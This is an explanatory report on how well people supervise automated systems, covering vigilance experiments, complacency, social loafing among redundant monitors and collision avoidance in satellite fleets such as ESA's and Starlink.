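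Giving people more to do has had mixed results. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. In other experiments, extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance worsened and the decline returned.

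In two experiments with a total of 123 participants, Rann and Almor had each person track a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some items in a stream and withholding responses to others. Performance declined on some measures but not others, and the declines began at different times, especially when the items came faster. Rann and Almor concluded that demand, boredom and changing priorities all contributed. The experiments show that a second task doesn't necessarily keep people alert. But 12 minutes is less than half of Mackworth's first period, and participants in the first experiment had already practised the detection task alone, so some of their later performance may reflect practice as well as fatigue.

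In a recent review, Klein and Feltmate expect several causes of the decline to operate together, in proportions that vary with the situation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, also conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline, though they highlight new studies in which greater interest and motivation reduced it. This uncertainty matters most when the manager of a monitoring desk is deciding whether to give operators more or less to do. Breaks and feedback are safer choices because both have worked in experiments, whatever the explanation for the decline. But feedback requires signals whose right answers are known, and a quiet desk may have very few unless someone inserts test signals.

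### Missing targets because they are rare

People also miss rare targets when they can take as long as they like. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that there was usually nothing to find and gave up sooner.

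This low-prevalence effect also appeared when Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners. Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect in computer security in 2018. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks, and attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. Analysts in a security operations centre do a different job, because software has already flagged every item they see as suspicious. But if most of those items are false alarms, the analysts are also searching for something rare.

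In the earlier example of a network with a million events a day, the detector caught 9 of 10 attacks, but fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts were real. If analysts missed 30 per cent of the real alerts, as Wolfe's volunteers did, the detector and analysts together would catch about six attacks in ten. That figure is an illustration, since nobody has shown that the laboratory rate carries over to analysts, but it shows why a detector's success rate can be a poor guide to how many attacks an organisation will stop.

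A stricter criterion for reporting signals probably accounts for part of the effect. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the group. As the share rose, people made more hits and more false alarms, which is what a looser criterion would produce. Observers may begin a watch expecting more signals than they get and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies in which this adjustment explained much of the growing strictness.

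People's expectations about how often signals appear can outlast the training that produced them. Several experiments have found that people who train with frequent signals later detect more than people who train with rare ones, even when both groups then face the same rate. Operators' training exercises should therefore probably contain many more faults than the job does. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* doesn't indicate how long the benefit lasts, and months of quiet shifts could well erase it.

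In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) examined rarity and time on watch together. Participants watched dots of two colours move along visible paths towards an object in the middle of the screen. Normally each dot turned away before hitting the object. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the participant had to press a button to deflect it. In one condition, half of the dots in that colour failed to turn, and in the other, 6 per cent did. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, in blocks of 110 seconds.

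When failures were frequent, people missed 29 per cent of them in the first block but improved to about 17 per cent. When failures were rare, the miss rate rose from 40 per cent in the first block to 76 per cent in the last. Each rare-failure block contained only two targets per person, so the figures for single blocks are rough, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards. Both conditions used the same display, so tiredness alone from watching moving dots for half an hour is unlikely to explain the gap.

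### Students, professionals and real control rooms

The decline in detection is not limited to students taking part for course credit. Mackworth began his experiments after a failure among trained radar observers. Practice can protect people from the decline, though. Fisk and Schneider trained participants over several hundred trials until they could detect a target almost automatically, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Experienced operators may have the same protection for familiar faults, but they are less likely to have it for faults they have never met.

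Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, studied professional air traffic controllers in a simulator. The controllers supervised traffic from Munich airport for 45 minutes. Software did nearly all the work, and the controllers intervened only if two aircraft came too close together. The researchers calculated an index of vigilance from recordings of ten controllers' electrical brain activity, and it fell significantly over the session. It also fell in a second session, in which the software handed work back to controllers whose vigilance seemed low.

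The index is limited evidence about safety. Sebastiani and colleagues built it by training a program to distinguish the first five minutes of a shorter session from the last five, on the assumption that vigilance had fallen in between. A similar fall in the index during the longer sessions shows that the controllers' brain activity changed consistently over time, but they might still have caught every conflict, and the published results don't include their detection rates. In a companion experiment, 13 students had to press a key as soon as a red circle appeared, and their reactions were significantly slower in the ninth minute than in the first. The index correlated only weakly with their reaction times (−0.24).

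Another difference between control rooms and laboratories is that an alarm usually stays on the screen until somebody acknowledges it, whereas a double jump on Mackworth's clock is over at once. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over a watch if the signal remains visible. The clock test is therefore most relevant to problems that trigger no alarm, such as a slow drift in a satellite's telemetry, and to brief chances to intervene, such as the last few seconds before an automatic manoeuvre. For an alert that waits in a queue, the low-prevalence effect is the bigger worry, because the operator may open the alert and wrongly dismiss it.

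Vigilance experiments isolate the problem of continuous watching well because they hold nearly everything else constant. The experimenter sets the pace, so watchers never face a growing backlog or have to choose which of many alerts to read first. Most watchers work alone, with no colleague to notice what they miss. The experimenter also decides what counts as a signal and usually provides no automatic detector, so researchers can learn little from these tasks about complacency (checking a reliable system too little) or the alert fatigue that builds up over months at work.

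Missing a double jump in Mackworth's experiment had no consequences. Real danger might keep an operator more attentive than any experiment can, although it didn't prevent the radar observers from missing submarines. Real faults are also far rarer than laboratory signals. Mackworth's participants saw about 48 double jumps in two hours, while an operator might wait months for a serious failure. An experiment with signals that rare would need years to collect enough detections to measure a decline.

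## Simulator experiments on supervising automation

In most vigilance experiments, people watch one thing without help from a machine. Control-room operators usually have several jobs at once, and software does much of the watching. Simulator experiments reproduce these conditions on a computer, with tasks that compete for attention and an automatic system that the experimenter can make fail. Much of the evidence on complacency comes from these experiments.

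### Relying on a system that is usually right

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people run a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

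After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at catching the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability, so boredom alone doesn't explain the misses. People with other work to do seem to have stopped checking a system once its behaviour became predictable. This is a problem because engineers normally try to make systems predictable.

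However, a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was careless, because even an ideal operator would miss some. Someone who must steer and monitor at the same time has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to give little of it to a system that rarely needs intervention.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, tested whether people with an automatic aid miss events they would otherwise have noticed. Eighty students ran a similar simulation for a little over an hour. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that told them when to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six more. Participants knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

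| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score, but participants who had it did much worse when it failed. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. (Skitka's discussion gives a detection rate of 65 per cent with the aid, but the averages imply 59 per cent.) Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have seen the errors by checking the gauges or map.

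On these figures, each mistake by the aid cancelled the benefit of about four correct prompts. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the aid would improve the total score as long as it was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. But this calculation treats all events as equally important. A manager would reach a different answer if the aid missed the events that could destroy a satellite.

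Participants thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so overrating it doesn't explain why they relied on it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The aid didn't make the work feel easier or improve anyone's steering, so there was no sign that it had freed attention for other tasks.

### Taking over when the automation fails

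After noticing a failure, the operator must work out what is happening and take over. People who have been watching automation do this more slowly than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris used a simulated car-navigation task to study how people take over when automation fails. Participants worked either alone or with a computer program that suggested decisions or made some or all of them. The program then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poorer situation awareness, which covers perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Participants with automation perceived the basic facts as well as those without, but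 understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants watching a program make decisions instead of making them themselves.

Their result supports Bainbridge's warning that operators can copy down readings without taking them in. It also suggests that operators may still need time to make sense of the readings even when all of them are on the screen. If an emergency leaves 30 seconds to act and the operator spends 20 of them understanding it, a fast response to the alarm won't help much.

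Some parts of a job seem safer to automate than others. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action.

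For a satellite operator, software that ranks close approaches by risk would be on the safer side of that boundary, and software that recommends a particular manoeuvre would be on the other. Recommendations may still be worth having if routine errors are common and software failures are rare or easy to recover from. But an organisation that relies on its operators to handle bad recommendations should expect those operators to do this less well than people who had planned the manoeuvres themselves.

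Cummings and Mitchell point out that situation awareness can suffer both when operators are too busy to attend to everything and when they are so idle that they become bored or complacent. This may help explain the long unnoticed waits in their drone experiment.

### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

According to Cummings and Mitchell, earlier simulations had found that one person could control one to twelve unmanned aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves. An operator who only changes each aircraft's destination may be able to handle many more than one who flies by hand and has little time for a second aircraft.

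People stay involved partly because they can handle situations that planning software can't. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe automated planners as faster than people at choosing routes and assigning vehicles to tasks, but brittle when something unexpected happens. People contribute judgement and experience, but they have less time to apply them to each vehicle when they supervise a larger fleet.

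In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets, to try to find the point at which performance breaks down. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control studies in which controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

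The number of vehicles one person can supervise clearly depends on what each vehicle needs, since four drones were enough to produce long delays in the other study. The similar numbers therefore don't establish a general human limit between 12 and 16. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US defence intelligence paper, found that research on a limit for spacecraft was lacking. It used research on air traffic control and remotely piloted vehicles instead, and found a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks. An operator who has to diagnose a fault on each spacecraft could presumably handle far fewer.

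### Where the 70 per cent limit comes from

Designers often assume that operators shouldn't be busy for more than 70 per cent of their time, a limit that Cummings and Mitchell took from earlier studies. A direct source for the figure is Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment, after which they suggested 70 per cent utilisation as a threshold for predicting when performance would deteriorate. They thought the threshold might apply to other kinds of work.

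An experiment with three fleet sizes can show that 16 missiles are too many, but not exactly where performance starts to decline. It also can't easily separate the effect of being busy from the other effects of having more missiles, because participants with 16 had more to remember and a more crowded display even when they had nothing to do.

Longer queues could also explain why performance gets worse at around 70 per cent utilisation, although the average wait doesn't jump suddenly at that level. For one operator, the telephone engineers' formula gives an average wait of one handling time at 50 per cent utilisation, 2.3 at 70 per cent, 4 at 80 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. The safe level depends on how long tasks can wait. If each task took a minute and could safely wait ten, the average wait would be within the deadline even at 90 per cent, but if tasks had to start within a minute, 50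 per cent would be too high.

Utilisation is also difficult to measure. Cummings and Mitchell count time spent perceiving and thinking as well as acting. A computer can record clicks and keystrokes but not thinking, so an operator puzzling over a fault may look idle. Two studies could therefore both report 70 per cent utilisation for different amounts of work. Utilisation also combines all kinds of interaction into one number, so twenty quick approvals could count the same as one long diagnosis, even though the approvals require far more switching between tasks.

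A gradual effect of utilisation may be more realistic than a fixed limit. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings simulated operators whose attention to the vehicles depended on their utilisation. For planning, 70 per cent utilisation seems a reasonable first guess that leaves some slack, but a control room should replace it with measurements of its own delays and errors. There is little basis for treating 65 per cent as safe or 75 per cent as dangerous.

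### Adding a second person

A common response to unreliable monitoring is to add a second person. If two people each miss a tenth of failures independently, both should miss the same failure only once in a hundred. But people who know they share a task aren't independent. They may make less effort because they expect a colleague to do the work, which psychologists call social loafing.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simulation with the faulty aid. Adding a second person made no significant difference. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, and only the first person could press the buttons. Skitka didn't measure how often each person checked the gauges, so the second person might have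 failed to help because of social loafing, distraction or poor communication.

The same experiment tested other common remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect, and telling people that they must verify the instructions didn't significantly reduce errors. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. This makes some sense, because operators can check an instruction they've been given, but nothing reminds them to look for an event the aid has missed.

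Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), researchers in Berlin, directly measured how much people checked automation. The 46 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, either alone or supposedly with a partner who monitored the same automatic process. Those who believed they had a partner checked the automation less. However, those working alone checked it so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better, so the experiment left open whether a second person helps when there is more room to improve.

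*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, measured how often 36 participants checked an automated system's diagnoses. Each participant received 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes while also ordering chemicals and changing coolant. To check a diagnosis fully, the participant had to open two readings. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment did not measure how many failures people found.

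People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Solo participants checked slightly more as the session went on, and paired participants slightly less. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs averaged 125. Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the solo average, and concluded that social loafing can cancel out the whole benefit of a second monitor.

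The figures don't quite justify that conclusion. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. They covered 125, so they may have kept about half of the expected gain. There were too few pairs to distinguish a modest benefit from none. It does seem safe to say that the second person added much less than this calculation predicts, and that the organisation would have paid both people.

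*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, which included actual failures. People who expected only their team's performance to count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the team as a whole did no better than one person. Social loafing largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and two people then did better than one. An organisation that records only whether a pair approved something therefore gives neither member much reason to check it carefully.

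Adding still more people could reduce the share of failures caught. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each new team member makes everyone less reliable. As an illustration, suppose one person catches 90 per cent of failures and each additional colleague lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people would together catch about 94 per cent, four would catch 91 per cent, and five would catch 83 per cent, fewer than one person alone. The 15-point drop is an assumption, and the figures are not a recommendation on team size.

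Real workplaces could have either more or less social loafing than these experiments. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, researchers who studied people teamed with a robot warned that laboratory participants know they are being watched. The researchers expected motivation to fall more during long, routine shifts with little feedback. But skilled workers may take more pride in their checks than students who are there for an hour. Cymek called for tests with such workers in their normal jobs.

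### Satellites and swarms

Much of this evidence comes from simulated aircraft and chemical plants, but a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme applied human-on-the-loop supervision to groups of satellites that inspect another spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained by trial and error in simulation to steer the satellites. A safety filter checks each action beforehand against 14 limits, including limits on movement, power and temperature, and changes the action if necessary. The operator chooses a trained controller, sets limits for the mission, and can override the controller with prepared commands.

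This design removes much of the need for speed, because the filter can correct a dangerous action without waiting for a person. The operator must still notice when the satellites are performing badly without breaking any limit, which is harder than responding to an alarm. The complacency experiments suggest that operators would be slow to notice this after a long period of good performance. Hobbs and colleagues developed a prototype display with members of the US Space Force but left testing how well it works for operators to later research. Their published tests of the controllers and the filter therefore don't show how many satellites one person could supervise.

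Controllers trained with the safety filter switched on tended to depend on it to correct risky positions. Engineers could encourage a controller to behave safely without the filter's help by penalising it each time the filter intervened. Human complacency has a different cause, but in both cases a dependable backup can weaken whatever it is supposed to protect.

Engineers working on drone swarms are also trying to adjust the automation to the operator's state. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes STEADFAST, a Dutch project developing and testing swarms for military and emergency teams. One idea is to estimate the operator's mental state, for example from electrical activity in the brain, and hand more work to the software when the operator is overloaded. Longo argues that tests should examine both how well the system performs and whether operators can still exercise judgement.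 In Sebastiani and colleagues' air traffic simulation, transferring work from the software to the operator didn't stop the vigilance index from falling.

### How often the automation fails in a simulator

A simulator lets researchers compare the same event with and without automation, as Skitka did, and record what operators look at before something goes wrong. Mistakes can also have consequences in the simulation. For example, a drone that nobody attends to may miss its target.

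In a simulator, the experimenter decides how often the automation fails. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes, or one every five and a half minutes. The operator of a mature system might see one mistake in several months. People would probably check less after months without a mistake, so the true miss rate could be higher than in the simulator, although professional training could lower it.

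Experiments in which failures are realistically rare need many participants. If each participant meets only one failure, an experiment needs about 100 participants to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points. Comparing two designs with the same precision takes nearly 200 participants per design. Researchers can recruit this many students, but qualified operators are harder to find.

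## Operating records from satellite fleets

Operating records can show how many events a real fleet produces, which simulator experiments can't. Satellite operators have published detailed figures on avoiding collisions, but far less on the rest of their work.

### From tracking to manoeuvre

Collision avoidance begins with surveillance networks, such as the US military's, which track objects in low Earth orbit down to about 10 centimetres across. ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019) puts the number of objects above that size at 34,000, with another 900,000 between 1 and 10 centimetres. The smaller objects can also end a mission, but most are too small to track, so operators get no warning of them.

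An operator who wants warnings submits the satellite's predicted path, including any planned manoeuvres. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares these paths with the catalogue. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes how software moves an imaginary box along the satellite's path and any object that enters the box triggers a conjunction data message. The message gives the time of closest approach and the predicted positions and velocities of both objects, with their uncertainties.

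The operator's software then calculates the probability of collision, which is the chance that the two objects will pass closer together than their combined radius. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects, the probability is roughly:

probability = R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

R is the combined radius, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty in the objects' relative position, expressed as a standard deviation. In an invented example, two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres are predicted to pass 500 metres apart.

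| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 in 83,000 | No |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes |
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No |

A low probability of collision can mean that tracking is so poor that the other object could be almost anywhere, a problem engineers call risk dilution. Better tracking at first makes a collision look more likely, and then rules it out. Most real warnings fade in the same way as new measurements come in over the week.

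If the probability of a collision is above the operator's threshold, typically 1 in 10,000 at ESA, an analyst reviews the case and several teams prepare a manoeuvre. They check that it will have the intended effect and won't steer the satellite towards another object, then upload the commands.

### How ESA narrows down its warnings

In 2019, a typical satellite in low Earth orbit received hundreds of collision warnings a week. For ESA's satellites, about two a week needed detailed follow-up by an analyst, which took hours, and each satellite made more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year on average. According to ESA's *Collision avoidance* (2021), an Earth-observing satellite like the Sentinels had a collision probability high enough to inform the team flying it about once a month, and it manoeuvred about once every four months.

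If "hundreds" means 300, analysts examined fewer than 1 per cent of the warnings in detail. ESA then had around fifteen missions in low orbit, which would need 30 detailed reviews a week at the 2019 rate. At three hours each, those reviews would take 90 hours, enough work for two or three people. Analysts can keep up with that volume, provided the software rarely discards an important warning.

Manoeuvres take up staff time and operating time as well as fuel. ESA describes one case where a fifteen-second burn interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours. It also had to keep experts available around the clock, and designing a manoeuvre still involved several manual steps. ESA expected this process to become far too slow as orbits filled up.

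Operators might save work by predicting early which warnings will fade. In 2019, ESA held an open competition to test whether machine learning could identify the conjunctions that would end as high-risk events. Its 2021 case study mentions the competition but doesn't give the results. Accuracy alone would be a poor test of such a model, because a program that labeled every warning harmless would nearly always be right. To be useful, a model has to predict the few conjunctions that remain dangerous better than simply assuming that the latest calculated probability will stay the same, and early enough to save analysts some work.

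By 2025, ESA had automated more of the process without removing the analyst. Schaus, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, describe new software that starts its calculations whenever new tracking data arrive and can process many conjunctions in parallel. The analyst can monitor and control it from a phone. For the Sentinels, the software sends alerts to the on-call phone of a dedicated team. This removes most of the need for constant attention, since an analyst has to be reachable at night but doesn't have to watch a screen.

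New members of the Sentinel team must pass a theory test and a simulated exercise. Team members write a short report on each conjunction they escalate, including any lessons from it. A manoeuvre that avoids one object may bring the satellite too close to another, and the analyst then has to adjust the plan by hand until every approach is acceptable. ESA planned to replace this manual adjustment with software that considers several conjunctions at once.

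Retiring the satellite Sentinel-1B required more judgement. To lower its orbit, ESA made three large burns every Tuesday and three every Thursday. If the burns were 1.5 per cent stronger or weaker than planned, the satellite drifted about 8 kilometres a day from its predicted path, so a dangerous approach could appear just after a burn. The software allowed for this uncertainty, but doing so diluted the calculated risk, as in the top row of the table.

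The team therefore added a worst-case calculation. It shifted the satellite's predicted position along its path, within the range of past errors, to the point where the satellite would pass closest to the other object. It then chose the uncertainty that gave the highest probability, which in the invented example would be roughly the middle row. The team ran the calculation four times a week and decided on Monday and Wednesday mornings whether the next burns should go ahead. It changed one set of burns because of an approach it would not otherwise have raised, and gave one warning about a risk that never materialised.

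This record is small, but it shows people correcting a weakness in their software's logic, which is a better use of an expert than approving routine manoeuvres. They could do this because they had hours or days for each decision and only two sets of burns a week to consider.

### Starlink's 47 manoeuvres an hour

SpaceX (2026) reported far larger numbers to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses Starlink. In the six months to 31 May 2026, its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. Together, they averaged about one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. The average rates per satellite that SpaceX reported imply a fleet of about 9,800.

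If every manoeuvre took a person one hour to review, 47 reviewers would have to be working at all times. With five employees for each round-the-clock position, SpaceX would need about 240 people. Keeping reviewers busy less than 70 per cent of the time would raise this to about 340, and either figure would triple if each review took three hours. These totals exclude warnings that analysts would examine and dismiss. At ESA's 2019 rate of two detailed reviews per satellite per week, a fleet of 9,800 would need nearly 20,000 reviews a week.

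A large company could employ several hundred reviewers, so having a human in the loop would be possible but very expensive. A human on the loop would do little good if one person had to watch every manoeuvre, with only 76 seconds for each.

Starlink satellites make these decisions themselves. According to Hejduk and colleagues, each satellite recalculates its position about every ten minutes and examines its planned path for the next 48 hours. It carries a list of nearby objects from conjunction data messages that SpaceX uploads. The Space Force squadron uses a large box when it screens Starlink satellites, so the list includes objects that would become a danger only if the satellite moved. If the planned path is too risky, the satellite checks others until it finds an acceptable one, then sends the new plan to the ground.

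For satellites in their normal orbits, the software usually fixes routine manoeuvres 12 hours in advance. After that, only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan. A manoeuvre typically happens within about five hours of the final decision, so a person would often have time to stop one that looked wrong. The difficulty for a human supervisor is therefore mainly the number of manoeuvres to check, rather than how quickly they happen.

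SpaceX moves a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. It also applies criteria based on the predicted miss distance. In the invented example, a Starlink satellite would already move when the uncertainty was 2 kilometres, while an ESA satellite would wait for better tracking. Such a cautious threshold would hardly be practical for ESA if every manoeuvre required hours of analysis and interrupted observations for perhaps eight hours. SpaceX made the extra manoeuvres practical by automating the analysis, although it says that they still carry considerable cost.

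The additional caution may also create work for other operators. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) write that a manoeuvre can make a satellite's position less certain, and cite a study that found errors of up to 40 kilometres immediately afterwards. Moving a satellite to avoid a tiny risk could therefore make other operators' warnings less reliable.

Thiele and colleagues also give SpaceX's earlier total of 148,696 manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or about 34 an hour. The 2026 total is 39 per cent higher. SpaceX's averages suggest that the fleet grew by about 19 per cent between the two periods and manoeuvres per satellite rose by about 17 per cent. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous the orbits became, because the same traffic produces more manoeuvres when SpaceX lowers its threshold for manoeuvring. According to Thiele and colleagues,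 the number of manoeuvres had historically doubled every six months, partly because SpaceX had lowered its thresholds.

Counting all close approaches above a fixed collision probability, whether or not the operator acted on them, would give a fairer trend. The Commission asked SpaceX how many close approaches it had identified and how many had led to action, but SpaceX answered with only the number of manoeuvres.

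The work isn't spread evenly. Ten satellites belonging to other operators accounted for 13,541 manoeuvres, about 6.5 per cent of the total. Starlink satellites moved to avoid one of them 1,809 times, about ten times a day. Four of the ten belonged to the same company, so an agreement with that company could settle hundreds of events at once.

People still have to agree on which satellite will move. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times during the six months. When another operator's satellite was passing through Starlink's orbits, the two operators typically agreed that the passing satellite would manoeuvre if the approach was still far off, and that Starlink would take over closer to the time. Starlink could then still move if the other satellite had not.

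SpaceX complained that poor data from other operators made collision avoidance harder. Some operators shared no predicted paths or contact details. Others submitted physically implausible paths or claimed to know their satellites' positions more precisely than they did. When SpaceX couldn't reach the operator of a satellite involved in a high-risk approach, it took responsibility for moving its own. SpaceX also wants regulators to impose reporting rules on its competitors, so it has an interest in making these complaints, but ESA also describes coordinating by email and telephone and calls for better data sharing.

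SpaceX's *Stargaze* (2026) describes a case in which speed did matter. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. Cameras that Starlink uses to navigate by the stars detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. SpaceX argues that its satellite might not have avoided the other one if tracking or screening had been slower, or if a person had needed to approve the manoeuvre.

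The case is stronger evidence for fast tracking than against human approval. An operator who relied on screening every eight hours could have missed the change entirely. Five hours would have left little time to run an analysis that takes hours and then have several teams prepare the commands. But an on-call engineer who received a finished plan could probably have approved it in time if few other plans arrived that night.

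### When two automated fleets meet

An automated satellite can easily avoid debris, because debris doesn't manoeuvre. Avoiding a satellite whose operator works slowly is also manageable. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA publishes its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them. This gives the screening process time to account for NASA's plans, but it prevents NASA from making quick changes.

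If both fleets can change course within hours, the agreement no longer works, because each satellite may plan its manoeuvre using an outdated path for the other. Both could then move in the same direction and cause the collision the manoeuvres were meant to prevent. Putting one fleet in charge of all avoidance manoeuvres doesn't solve this, because the other may be making a routine adjustment at the same time. Hejduk and colleagues also thought this arrangement unlikely to work with several large automated fleets.

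NASA's four small Starling satellites, built to plan their own manoeuvres, were going into orbit close to part of the Starlink fleet, so NASA and SpaceX designed a central service that would screen a new path in less than a minute. An operator could submit a path just to explore it, submit one to adopt only if it was safe, or declare the path its satellite was going to follow.

One option considered early on was to have the service reject any path that created a dangerous approach. This would often have put the burden on whichever operator submitted an update last, giving operators a reason to update less often. A solar storm could also have made safe paths dangerous without anybody changing a plan.

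They settled on a shared list of dangerous approaches. For each one, an operator can claim responsibility for moving, refuse it, or leave the question open. For example, if one operator refuses because its satellite has lost contact with the ground, the other knows it must act. The operator that claims responsibility submits a new path for screening, and the other should avoid changing course. Regulators can later examine the record to see who failed to act.

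The arrangement can still be unfair. If one fleet has to commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before an encounter and the other only 12 hours before, the faster fleet could wait each time until the slower one had to move. Hejduk and colleagues left this problem to guidance from the licensing authorities.

For the trial, the teams planned to lower the threshold so that the satellites could practise on approaches that posed little danger. People would be on the loop for these practice cases, monitoring the system with switches to stop it. They would be in the loop for any serious approach, which they would handle by hand.

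According to NASA, Starling accepted responsibility through the service before making the avoidance manoeuvre mentioned earlier. This showed that two automated fleets could settle which would move, without a telephone call. NASA's report describes only this success and doesn't give the number of attempts or how often people intervened, so it can't show how reliable the arrangement would be across thousands of encounters.

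SpaceX has since opened its screening service to others. SmallSat News (2026) reported in August that outside operators could upload their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres and receive automated warnings for free. The service could replace many calls and emails, but if most operators came to depend on it, a single failure could leave many fleets without warnings at once.

### The CRASH Clock

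Thiele and colleagues estimated how long satellites could go without avoiding each other. Their CRASH Clock is the average time until a possible collision in low Earth orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation. The calculation treats tracked objects like molecules in a gas. For satellites spread through a thin shell around the Earth, the collision rate is:

collision rate = ½ × n² × A × v × V

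Here n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A is the target area within which an approach counts as a collision, v is the typical approach speed between satellites, and V is the volume of the shell. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites in a shell quadruples the expected collisions. For the most crowded Starlink shell in June 2025, the formula gave one possible collision about every 11 days. Including other shells and other kinds of object gave one every 5.5 days for the whole of low Earth orbit.

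The chance of at least one possible collision within t days is 1 − e^(−t / clock value). The chances below are calculated from a few of the published values.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within one day | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% | 2% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% | 42% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% | 70% |

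The 2022 value comes from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026), a web page that tracks the measure. The other values come from Thiele and colleagues, who updated their paper in 2026.

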